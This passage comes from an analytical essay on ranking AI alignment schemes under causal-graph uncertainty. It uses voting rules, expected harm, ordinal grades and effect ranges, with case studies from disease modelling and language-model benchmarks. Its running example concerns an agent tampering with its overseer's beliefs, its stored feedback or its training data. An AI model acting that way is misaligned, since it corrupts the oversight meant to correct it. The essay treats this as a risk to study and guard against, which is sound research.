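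| 1.5 | 2.18 | 2.25 | 2.25 | A |
| 2 | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.50 | C |
| 10 | 8.55 | 10.75 | 6.50 | C |

When the harm is set to 10, C wins easily, even though 75% of the credence is in hypotheses under which another scheme is safer. No rule that uses only rankings and credences could respond to this change. Multiplying every count under H3 by ten leaves its ranking at C > A > B, so the ballots are the same whether the harm under H3 is minor or catastrophic.

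The winner depends on how many times as bad nodes are under H3. B wins if the figure is below 1.2, A wins between 1.2 and 1.8, and C wins above 1.8. An analyst who is sure the figure is at least 2 can choose C without estimating it more precisely. If the analyst thinks it is somewhere between 1 and 2, any of the three schemes could win.

The result also depends on which nodes are worse. Suppose the extra harm applies only to the three nodes in B that e2 adds, namely the overseer's beliefs, standards and later verdicts. If the harm is 10 for each of those nodes, the totals are 1.80 for A, 8.50 for B and 2.00 for C, so A wins instead of C. To choose between these versions, the analyst has to say exactly what would go wrong.

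Expected counts still depend on how finely the graph is drawn. Merging A's three unsafe nodes into one cuts its expected count to 0.60 and makes A the winner. A measure of actual harm would not have this defect, because redrawing the graph doesn't change how much harm occurs.

Comparing amounts of harm also avoids the problem in the earlier case of P, Q and S, where voting at each step led to a worse result under both hypotheses. After the evidence raises the probability of J to 60%, P has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 3.4 expected unsafe nodes and S has 2. The analyst therefore keeps S, provided an unsafe node is about as bad under J as under K.

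### When averaging over graphs changes the decision

In *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*, Kaptein (2025) asks when it is worth calculating an expected loss over several graphs instead of adopting the most probable one. In the paper's main example, a government finds that people who attend job training are more likely to be employed. Either training helps people find work, or people with good prospects are more likely to seek training. If the first explanation has a probability of 60% given the data, common practice is to act as if it were certain.

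According to Kaptein, averaging helps most when there is real doubt about the graph, the graphs recommend very different actions, and the loss is sensitive to the action. The running example fits this description. The most credible hypothesis, H1, recommends A. When every node has a weight of 1, switching from A to the scheme with the lowest expected count reduces that count by only 0.05 of a node. When nodes have ten times that weight under H3, switching from A to C reduces the expected loss by 2.05.

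Kaptein tested the idea on 6,400 simulated datasets with two variables. The decision was how strongly to intervene, and the averaging method scaled the intervention down in proportion to the probability that it would work. Its average loss was 0.144 lower than the usual method's with one technique for estimating the graph's probability and 0.062 lower with another. The advantage was largest in small samples, where the direction of causation was least certain.

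The paper also gives a formula for the minimum benefit of averaging, but it doesn't always hold. If the loss is proportional to the distance from the best action and one graph has 60% of the credence, the expected loss is lowest at that graph's best action. Both methods then choose that action, so the benefit is zero, but the formula gives a positive number.

Kaptein warns that when losses have a hard threshold and two graphs imply opposite effects, a compromise between their recommended actions may be so weak that it fails under both. This is a reason not to blend recommendations, but the analyst can still use expected loss, because calculating it for the compromise would reveal the failure. Similarly, a mixture of A and C would be a new alignment scheme, and the analyst would have to draw its diagram and assess it separately.

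More seriously, averaging can do worse than choosing one graph if the probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often the graphs turn out to be right. Kaptein considers better calibration perhaps the most important need for practical use. An analyst of AI systems that don't exist yet has no track record to check the probabilities against.

### Grades on a shared scale

An analyst who can't defend exact amounts of harm may still be able to sort harms into broad levels. *Theory choice with ordinal grading* (Boyer-Kassem, 2026) proposes a similar approach for scientific theories. A scientist grades each theory on each criterion instead of ranking the theories, and uses the same scale, such as Excellent, Good or Poor, for every criterion. For alignment schemes, the grades could be none, mild and severe. This scale doesn't specify how much worse severe harm is than mild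 harm.

Grades fall outside Arrow's framework because they contain information that rankings leave out. They let an analyst compare harms across hypotheses, for example by judging mild harm under H1 to be better than severe harm under H3. Two sets of grades can also differ yet produce the same rankings, since the lower-ranked scheme's harm might be mild in one set and severe in the other. Adapting work by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, Boyer-Kassem shows that infinitely many rules for combining grades always give a coherent ranking, treat the criteria and theories impartially, and never reverse the order of two theories because a third becomes available.

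Some of these rules convert grades into points, but the points are arbitrary. Boyer-Kassem prefers Majority Judgment, which gives each option its median grade and breaks ties by comparing the grades around the median. To apply it here, we could grade harm as none if there are no unsafe nodes, mild if there are one or two, and severe if there are three or more.

| Hypothesis | Credence | A | B | C |
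|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 40% | none | mild | mild |
| H2 | 35% | severe | mild | mild |
| H3 | 25% | severe | severe | mild |

To find the median, we line up a scheme's grades from best to worst and take the one at the 50% mark. A's median is severe, while B's and C's are mild. C wins the tie with B because its harm is never severe, so the ranking is C > B > A. Scoring harm in points instead could change the winner. C has the least expected harm if none counts as 0, mild as 1 and severe as 2, but A has the least if severe counts as 1.5.

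The winner also depends on where the boundaries between grades are set. If two unsafe nodes count as severe, C is severe under every hypothesis and B wins. Grades therefore need a definition that doesn't refer to the node count. For example, harm could be mild if engineers would notice the problem and could reverse it, and severe if they couldn't. The definition must also be the same for every hypothesis and every scheme. If severe meant only "the worst scheme on this list", grades would just be rankings, and adding a scheme could change the grades of the old ones.

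The median is also a questionable choice when the voters are hypotheses. Boyer-Kassem values it partly because it limits the effect of a single mistaken grade, but a low grade from a minority of hypotheses may be an accurate warning. Suppose one scheme has a 51% chance of being harmless and a 49% chance of causing severe harm, while another is certain to cause mild harm. Majority Judgment ranks the first scheme higher. A more cautious analyst could keep the grades but replace the median with the grade at the 90% mark, counting from the least harmful. In the table above, A and B would then be graded severe and C mild.

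A group of analysts must also choose whether to first combine each analyst's grades across the hypotheses or the group's grades under each hypothesis. Boyer-Kassem gives an example with three scientists, three criteria and two theories in which the equivalent choice changes which theory wins. The same could happen to three analysts who each grade two schemes under three hypotheses. Boyer-Kassem recommends starting with each scientist as the default, because scientists may interpret a criterion differently. Analysts who have agreed on precise hypotheses have less reason to start with each analyst, and starting with each hypothesis would show how the group judges each scheme under it.

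### Ranges and guarantees across graphs

Both expected harm and median grades require credences. An analyst who doesn't trust them can instead calculate the lowest and highest values across all plausible graphs. *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for doing this when there are too many graphs to check one by one. The user lists the arrows that are certainly present and those that are certainly absent, and an algorithm searches the remaining possibilities for the smallest and largest causal effect.

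One test of the method used data about 747 children with low birth weight, some of whom had received specialist home visits. The test scores were simulated so that the true effect was known. The estimated range was 2.4 to 7.2 points, and the true effect was 4.7. From that range, one can conclude that the visits helped, but not whether they would be worth their cost if that required a gain of at least 5 points. The method assumes no hidden common causes, and its ranges are often wider than necessary. In simulations with linear effects, they were on average about two and a half times as wide as the true ranges.

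Allowing more arrows makes a range safer but less informative. *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026) illustrates this with a small graph. With the correct graph, the outer limits for the effect were 0.01 and 0.41, so the effect was positive. One false arrow widened them to −0.23 and 0.59, and two widened them to −0.35 and 0.67. The wider ranges still contained the correct one but no longer showed whether the effect was positive or negative.

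In the running example, the ranges are 0 to 3 unsafe nodes for A, 1 to 4 for B and exactly 2 for C. They overlap, so they don't settle the order, although an analyst who cares only about the worst case would choose C. Ranges can overlap even when one scheme is safer under every hypothesis. For example, one scheme might have 0 and 3 unsafe nodes under two hypotheses, while another has 1 and 4. It is better to calculate the range of the difference between the two schemes across the hypotheses, and in this case the difference is always one node.

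Another approach is to require success under every graph, or under a set share of them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) applies this to people who have been refused something, such as a loan, by an automated system and want to know what to change. In one example, the data don't show whether savings reduce a mortgage applicant's debt or debt prevents the applicant from saving. The easiest successful action under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt succeeds under both and takes only slightly more effort. Choosing between the two easiest actions would miss this option.

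Li and colleagues count the graphs under which an action succeeds instead of averaging its scores, so that a large success under one graph can't make up for failures under others. This resembles ranking alignment schemes by their chance of meeting a standard. It is sensible if all failures are about equally bad, but like a vote, it ignores how bad each one is.

Requiring success under every graph may leave no acceptable action. In a simulation with 1,000 refused applicants and 20 graphs that fit the data equally well, this requirement produced recommendations for 341 people, of which 251 worked. Lowering the requirement to 80% of the graphs produced 436 recommendations, but only 184 worked. All 436 had passed a fresh check against the 80% requirement. When the 20 graphs have equal weight, an action can still pass while failing under four of them, and one of those four may be the true graph.

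## What happens when real models vote?

Epidemiologists have combined the rankings of disease models by voting, and computer scientists have treated test results as votes on which language model is best. These studies show how often voting rules give different results, and how often majority preferences form cycles, when the rankings come from real models.

### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

When several teams model the same outbreak, officials usually average their projections and choose the intervention with the best average. Probert, Nicol and colleagues proposed ranking the interventions within each model instead, then combining the rankings (*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, 2022). One reason is that two teams may define "hospitalized cases" differently, and ranking within each model keeps the definition fixed.

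Another reason is that one extreme projection can dominate an average. Suppose officials should take action 1 if the predicted outcome is below 25 and action 2 otherwise, and four models predict 0, 200, 10 and 20. Three of the predictions support action 1, but the average of all four is 57.5, which supports action 2.

The comparison covered four voting rules, which were plurality, the Borda count, the Alternative Vote and the Coombs method. The last two eliminate options one at a time until one has more than half of the first places. The Alternative Vote removes the option with the fewest first places, while the Coombs method removes the option with the most last places. After each removal, every ballot counts for its highest remaining option.

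The first case study used 37 models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa. Each model projected the number of cases in a population of 10,000 under six options. One option was to do nothing. The others were to cut transmission by 30% in the community, at funerals or in hospitals, to cut the death rate among patients by 30%, or to raise the share of patients in hospital by 30%. Each model cast one ballot, ranking the options from fewest projected cases to most. An option earned 6 Borda points for each first place, down to 1 for each last place. The table shows the top three options.

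| Option | First places | Second places | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer funerals | 59.5% | 16.2% | 197 |
| Less transmission in the community | 27.0% | 64.9% | 191 |
| Lower death rate | 8.1% | 18.9% | 158 |

All four rules chose safer funerals, but plurality and both elimination rules were bound to, because 22 of the 37 models ranked it first. Pairwise majority, which the study didn't include, would have chosen it for the same reason. Only Borda could have given a different result, and it nearly did. Adding two models that ranked community measures first and safer funerals last would have given community measures a 203 to 199 win, even though 22 of the 39 models would still have ranked safer funerals first.

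Averaging the projections gave a different answer, ranking community measures first. (According to the paper's abstract, averaging and voting agreed in both case studies, but the results section shows they disagreed on Ebola.) Probert and colleagues see this difference as an advantage of voting, since outliers can distort an average. But an option can also have the best average because it helps most in the models that predict the worst epidemics. If those models are credible, officials may want to give them extra influence, just as an analyst might want to give H3 more weight if its unsafe nodes are far more harmful.

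### One outbreak, two objectives

The second case study simulated an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a livestock disease, in a county resembling Cumbria in England. Four models each simulated five interventions 100 times, which gave 400 ballots. The researchers excluded a fifth model because it could simulate only four of the interventions.

When the objective was to cull as few cattle as possible, vaccination within 10 km of infected farms won under all four voting rules. It had 42.1% of first places and 1,635 Borda points, compared with 1,527 points for vaccination within 3 km. Culling within 3 km of infected farms had the fewest points and came last on 56.4% of the ballots. When the objective was to end the outbreak quickly, culling within 3 km won under every rule, with 55.9% of first places. Averaging the projections gave the same winners for both objectives.

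The models and their causal assumptions were the same in both votes, so the reversal came entirely from the change in objective. An analyst who ranks alignment schemes by counting unsafe nodes is also choosing an objective. Someone who cared most about being able to correct a system after deployment might rank A, B and C differently under every hypothesis. Voting among hypotheses can't determine which objective to use.

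The 400 ballots came from only four models. Each model's 100 ballots differ because of chance events in the simulation, such as which farm the disease reaches next. More runs would measure that variation more precisely but would not add another account of how the disease spreads.

### Adding random and biased models

Probert and colleagues then tested how easily extra models could change the result, first by adding models that ranked the interventions at random, up to about ten times the original number. Random ballots favour no option on average, so they change the winner only when chance differences exceed the original lead. In the foot-and-mouth case, the original winner still won more than 60% of the time under every rule, even with the maximum number of random models. Plurality was the most resistant to change in both case studies. Borda was highly sensitive in the Ebola case, where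 community measures often overtook safer funerals because many of the real models had ranked community measures second.

The researchers also added biased models, which always ranked the same option first and the others at random. These mattered only if they favoured an option that already had substantial support. When the objective was to end the foot-and-mouth outbreak quickly, one or two biased models were enough to change the winner under every rule, since each added 100 ballots to the original 400.

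In the Ebola case, it again took fewer biased models to change the winner under Borda than under the other rules. Each model biased towards community measures gives them 6 points and gives safer funerals an average of 3, so on average two such models erase safer funerals' 6-point lead and a third reverses it. Under plurality, community measures would need 13 biased models to overcome a lead of 22 first places to 10.

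This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Several models may favour the same option because they share a structure, which has the same effect as listing slightly different versions of H1. As a simple check, Probert and colleagues suggest repeating the vote with each model left out in turn. In the running example with equal votes, the Borda count is a three-way tie, but C wins without H1, A wins without H2, and B wins without H3.

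### Why disease models often agree on the order

Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams with 17 models to compare four policies for reopening workplaces in a typical US county of 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Projections of total infections under immediate reopening varied widely, but that policy ranked worst for infections in every model. The rest of the order was also largely the same across models. Keeping workplaces closed was best for public health, and reopening later was better than reopening sooner. The order was reversed when policies were ranked by the number of days that workplaces stayed closed.

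The researchers averaged the teams' probability distributions instead of holding a vote. The teams agreed so much on the order that a vote would probably have given a similar ranking for each health objective. The average also gave officials information that a ranking leaves out. For example, a county with 200 hospital beds had a 34% chance of running out if it reopened two weeks after the peak, compared with 11% if it stayed closed.

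Part of the apparent disagreement between models came from different definitions. In the first round, teams counted the days of closure from different dates, so the same six-month policy could last 184, 228 or 244 days. After discussing each other's anonymized results, the teams all used the same definition. Analysts who draw causal graphs could benefit from a similar second round. If one analyst counts a reward model as something the agent should leave alone and another doesn't, their rankings may differ even though they agree on every arrow.

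Agreement on the order can also come from the choice of options. In *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?*, Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024) built 2,091 versions of a simple epidemic model that differed only in how fast the disease spread and how fast people recovered. They used each version to compare three options: reducing transmission by 30% through measures such as masks, vaccinating about 1% of susceptible people per day, and doing nothing. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every option has the same average rank.

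For randomly chosen sets of models, W averaged 0.8. Much of this agreement arose because every model ranked doing nothing last. Without that option, the average fell to 0.19. Among models with similar assumptions, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.75.

The same thing can happen with alignment schemes. In the running example, A, B and C all have the same average rank, so W is 0. Suppose the analyst adds a scheme with no safeguards, which comes last under every hypothesis. W rises to 0.6, but A, B and C still form a cycle. High agreement is therefore informative only if it remains after the analyst removes the obviously bad schemes.

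Real COVID-19 projections show a similar pattern. Wade-Malone and colleagues analysed 14 rounds of a US project in which four to nine models compared four scenarios, usually an optimistic one, a pessimistic one and two in between. Across 52 locations, at least three-quarters of the models agreed on the rank of the optimistic scenario about 70% of the time, and the same was true of the pessimistic scenario. For the two intermediate scenarios, they reached that level of agreement 37% and 33% of the time. A safety analyst is likely to need the most help with the middle of the list, because they can reject a clearly unsafe scheme without a vote.

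### Metrics as voters

AI researchers face a similar problem when they combine many test results into one leaderboard. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treated AI models as candidates and test tasks as voters, and applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks that use only rankings. In experiments on 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more easily irrelevant changes altered the leaderboard.

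Arrow's theorem shows that voting can go wrong, but not how often it does. Gordienko and colleagues, whose tests for coherent majorities were described earlier, also measured how often majorities of metrics are coherent. They used results for 22 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. The voters were six metrics: four closely related measures of accuracy, plus running time and output length. They combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics and each of the 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 profiles.

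The majority ranking was coherent in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. With three metrics, the advantage was much larger for nine models (80.0% compared with 14.2%) than for three (98.3% compared with 94.4%).

These seemingly encouraging figures depend heavily on which metrics are included in the vote. The next table covers all profiles with three metrics.

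| Metrics voting | Coherent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy metrics, one efficiency metric | 99.94% |
| One accuracy metric, running time and length | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics differ mainly in how they treat extra text and small differences in formatting, so they rank the models almost identically. When two of the three voters nearly match, the majority ranking is essentially theirs. The three metrics in the last row measure different things. Three random rankings of the same sets of models would be coherent about 80% to 83% of the time, so these majorities were no more coherent than chance.

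A high rate of coherence can thus mean that some voters are near-copies. An analyst who lists several causal graphs based on variants of one theory will probably get a coherent majority ranking, but this may just be the ranking that theory gives. Hypotheses that differ about unrelated parts of the training process are more like accuracy, time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues also searched for cycles directly and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is consistent with the high rate above, because the search covered a wider range of metrics and counted a subject if any three metrics produced a cycle among any three models. The 22 models form 1,540 sets of three and the metrics form 20, which gives 30,800 combinations per subject. The result shows that cycles are easy to find in a large benchmark, but not that a typical comparison contains one.

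One of the cycles has the same pattern as the running example. In formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. So GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each by two metrics to one.

Borda avoids cycles, but adding a model can reverse the order of two others, as in the earlier example with scheme A′. For each subject, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least one pair of the original models. In world history, for example, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models,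 but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down the ranking for time.

*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) reports a test of language models on a financial task that produced no majority cycles, with one model beating all the others. It notes that cycles are more likely with larger and more varied sets of models, and warns that two rules may disagree because a metric barely distinguishes the models. Unsafe-node counts can have the same defect when many schemes tie and the tie-breaking rule settles most of the ranking.

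### A shortlist when there is no ranking

When a profile fails conditions such as single-peakedness, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for a complete majority ranking, then for an overall winner, and finally for the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. They advise reporting this group, known as the Smith set, along with the conflicting votes inside it. They tried the procedure on MMLU and on two collections of tests for simpler machine-learning methods, PMLB and OpenML, using three metrics as voters in each case. The metrics were accuracy, time and length for MMLU; accuracy and two measures of robustness for PMLB; and accuracy and two measures of computing time for OpenML.

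| Benchmark | Profiles | Meet a sufficient condition | Complete majority ranking | One option beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4,731 | 65% | 81% | 84% |
| PMLB | 63 | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML | 80 | 5% | 50% | 76% |

The OpenML results show why votes are worth counting even when a profile fails the conditions. Only 4 of the 80 datasets met a condition, but 61 had an overall winner. Of the remaining 19, 18 had a Smith set smaller than the full list.

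Picking a winner was also more reliable than ranking every model. The researchers repeatedly drew new samples of the MMLU questions and recalculated all three metrics. For profiles that originally had a coherent ranking, the winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of the samples on average, while the full ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. A funder who needs only one scheme can likewise ignore much of the uncertainty about how the others rank.

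A Smith set can include schemes that nobody should choose. If we add A′ to the running example and every hypothesis ranks it just below A, A′ still beats B by two to one. A Smith set that contains B must also contain A′, so the set becomes A, A′, B and C. An analyst should therefore first remove any scheme that ranks below some other scheme under every hypothesis.

The procedure also leaves the final choice to another criterion. Gordienko and colleagues suggest choosing the most accurate model from the group if accuracy is the main concern. An analyst of alignment schemes could choose the scheme with the lowest worst-case count, but in the running example the Smith set contains all three schemes, so that criterion alone would decide the result.

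### Rigging the vote

Leaderboards give developers a reason to train models on the test questions. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) treat this as a form of bribery, in which the tasks are voters and training on a task moves the developer's model to the top of that task's ranking. They proved that finding the set of tasks that would rig a benchmark with the least training effort is NP-hard under the Borda count, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. However, standard software could solve the problem for real benchmarks, so this difficulty offers little protection in practice.

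The table gives the median number of tasks that a developer would have to train on to bring its model to first place. The benchmarks are MMLU and a set of 24 reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard, on which 4,507 models had results. A model's mean win rate is the share of models that it matches or beats on a task, averaged over tasks. If there are no ties, it gives the same ranking as Borda.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
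|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

To win by pairwise majority, a model never needs training on more than about half of the tasks, because a model that comes first on 29 of 57 subjects has a majority against every rival. Under mean win rate, the other 28 subjects still count, so a model that does badly on them can rank below a rival that does well on all 57.

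Borda was the easiest rule to manipulate in the Ebola results, but that study measured something different. Probert and colleagues added new voters to a close contest, and those voters could rank the leading option near the bottom. In the benchmark study, the voters stay the same and training only raises the developer's own model, which typically starts far behind the leader. Borda's advantage is less clear for models already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, 0.49% of models could reach first place by training on at most five tasks under mean win rate, compared with 0.33% under pairwise majority.

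The calculations assume that training on a task gives a perfect score and has no effect on other tasks, so real developers would probably gain less. Resistance to rigging is only one consideration in choosing a rule. The benchmark suite HELM originally used mean win rate, but a 2025 version switched to average scores, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are on the list.

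Someone who helps to choose the hypotheses could manipulate a vote among causal graphs by adding several that favour one scheme. A developer who knows the list could instead design a scheme to do well under those particular hypotheses. Suppose the developers of scheme A block the route from the agent's actions to the stored feedback. A's count falls to 0 under H2 and H3, and A wins under every rule discussed here. If the block works and there is no other route, A is safer. But the agent might still reach the training set by a route that none of the three hypotheses includes, and then A's count would improve much more than its safety. A regulator could make it harder to design for the list by asking a separate group to draw some of the hypotheses after developers have submitted their schemes.

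### How causal graphs differ from these voters

Disease models are a closer analogy for causal graphs than metrics are. Causal graphs are rival hypotheses about the structure of one world, and disease models likewise give conflicting accounts of how the same disease behaves. Metrics for accuracy and time can both be right about a language model, since it can be both accurate and slow, so a cycle among metrics represents a conflict between real goals.

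Even so, the Ebola study had 37 models, while an analyst of alignment schemes might have only three or four hypotheses. Probert and colleagues warn that voting becomes unpredictable with very few models. In the foot-and-mouth study they got more ballots by running each model many times, but the path test has no random element, so repeating it on the same graph gives the same count. An analyst could redraw each graph at several levels of detail to see whether its ranking changes, which would show how reliable each ballot is without adding hypotheses.

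The hypotheses are also likely to share more assumptions than the models in the COVID-19 study, which came from 16 separate teams. Agreement among the hypotheses may therefore reflect those assumptions more than the merits of the schemes.

Epidemiologists can also compare their projections with what happened. Shea and colleagues found 84 US counties of about the right size that had kept stay-at-home orders in place. The median death count was 48, compared with a projection of 73, and the projected range was wide enough to include most of the counties. This supports the models' estimates for one policy but doesn't test their ranking of all four, which would require similar counties that had followed the other three.

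No such record exists for alignment schemes in systems that nobody has built. But researchers have one advantage over epidemiologists, because they can train copies of the same small model under several schemes and compare the results directly. The MONA experiments did this for two training methods, with and without an arrow from outcomes to approval. Such tests can show whether a ranking is right for the systems tested and change an analyst's credence in particular arrows. They can't rule out that a more capable agent would have a route that the small model never found.
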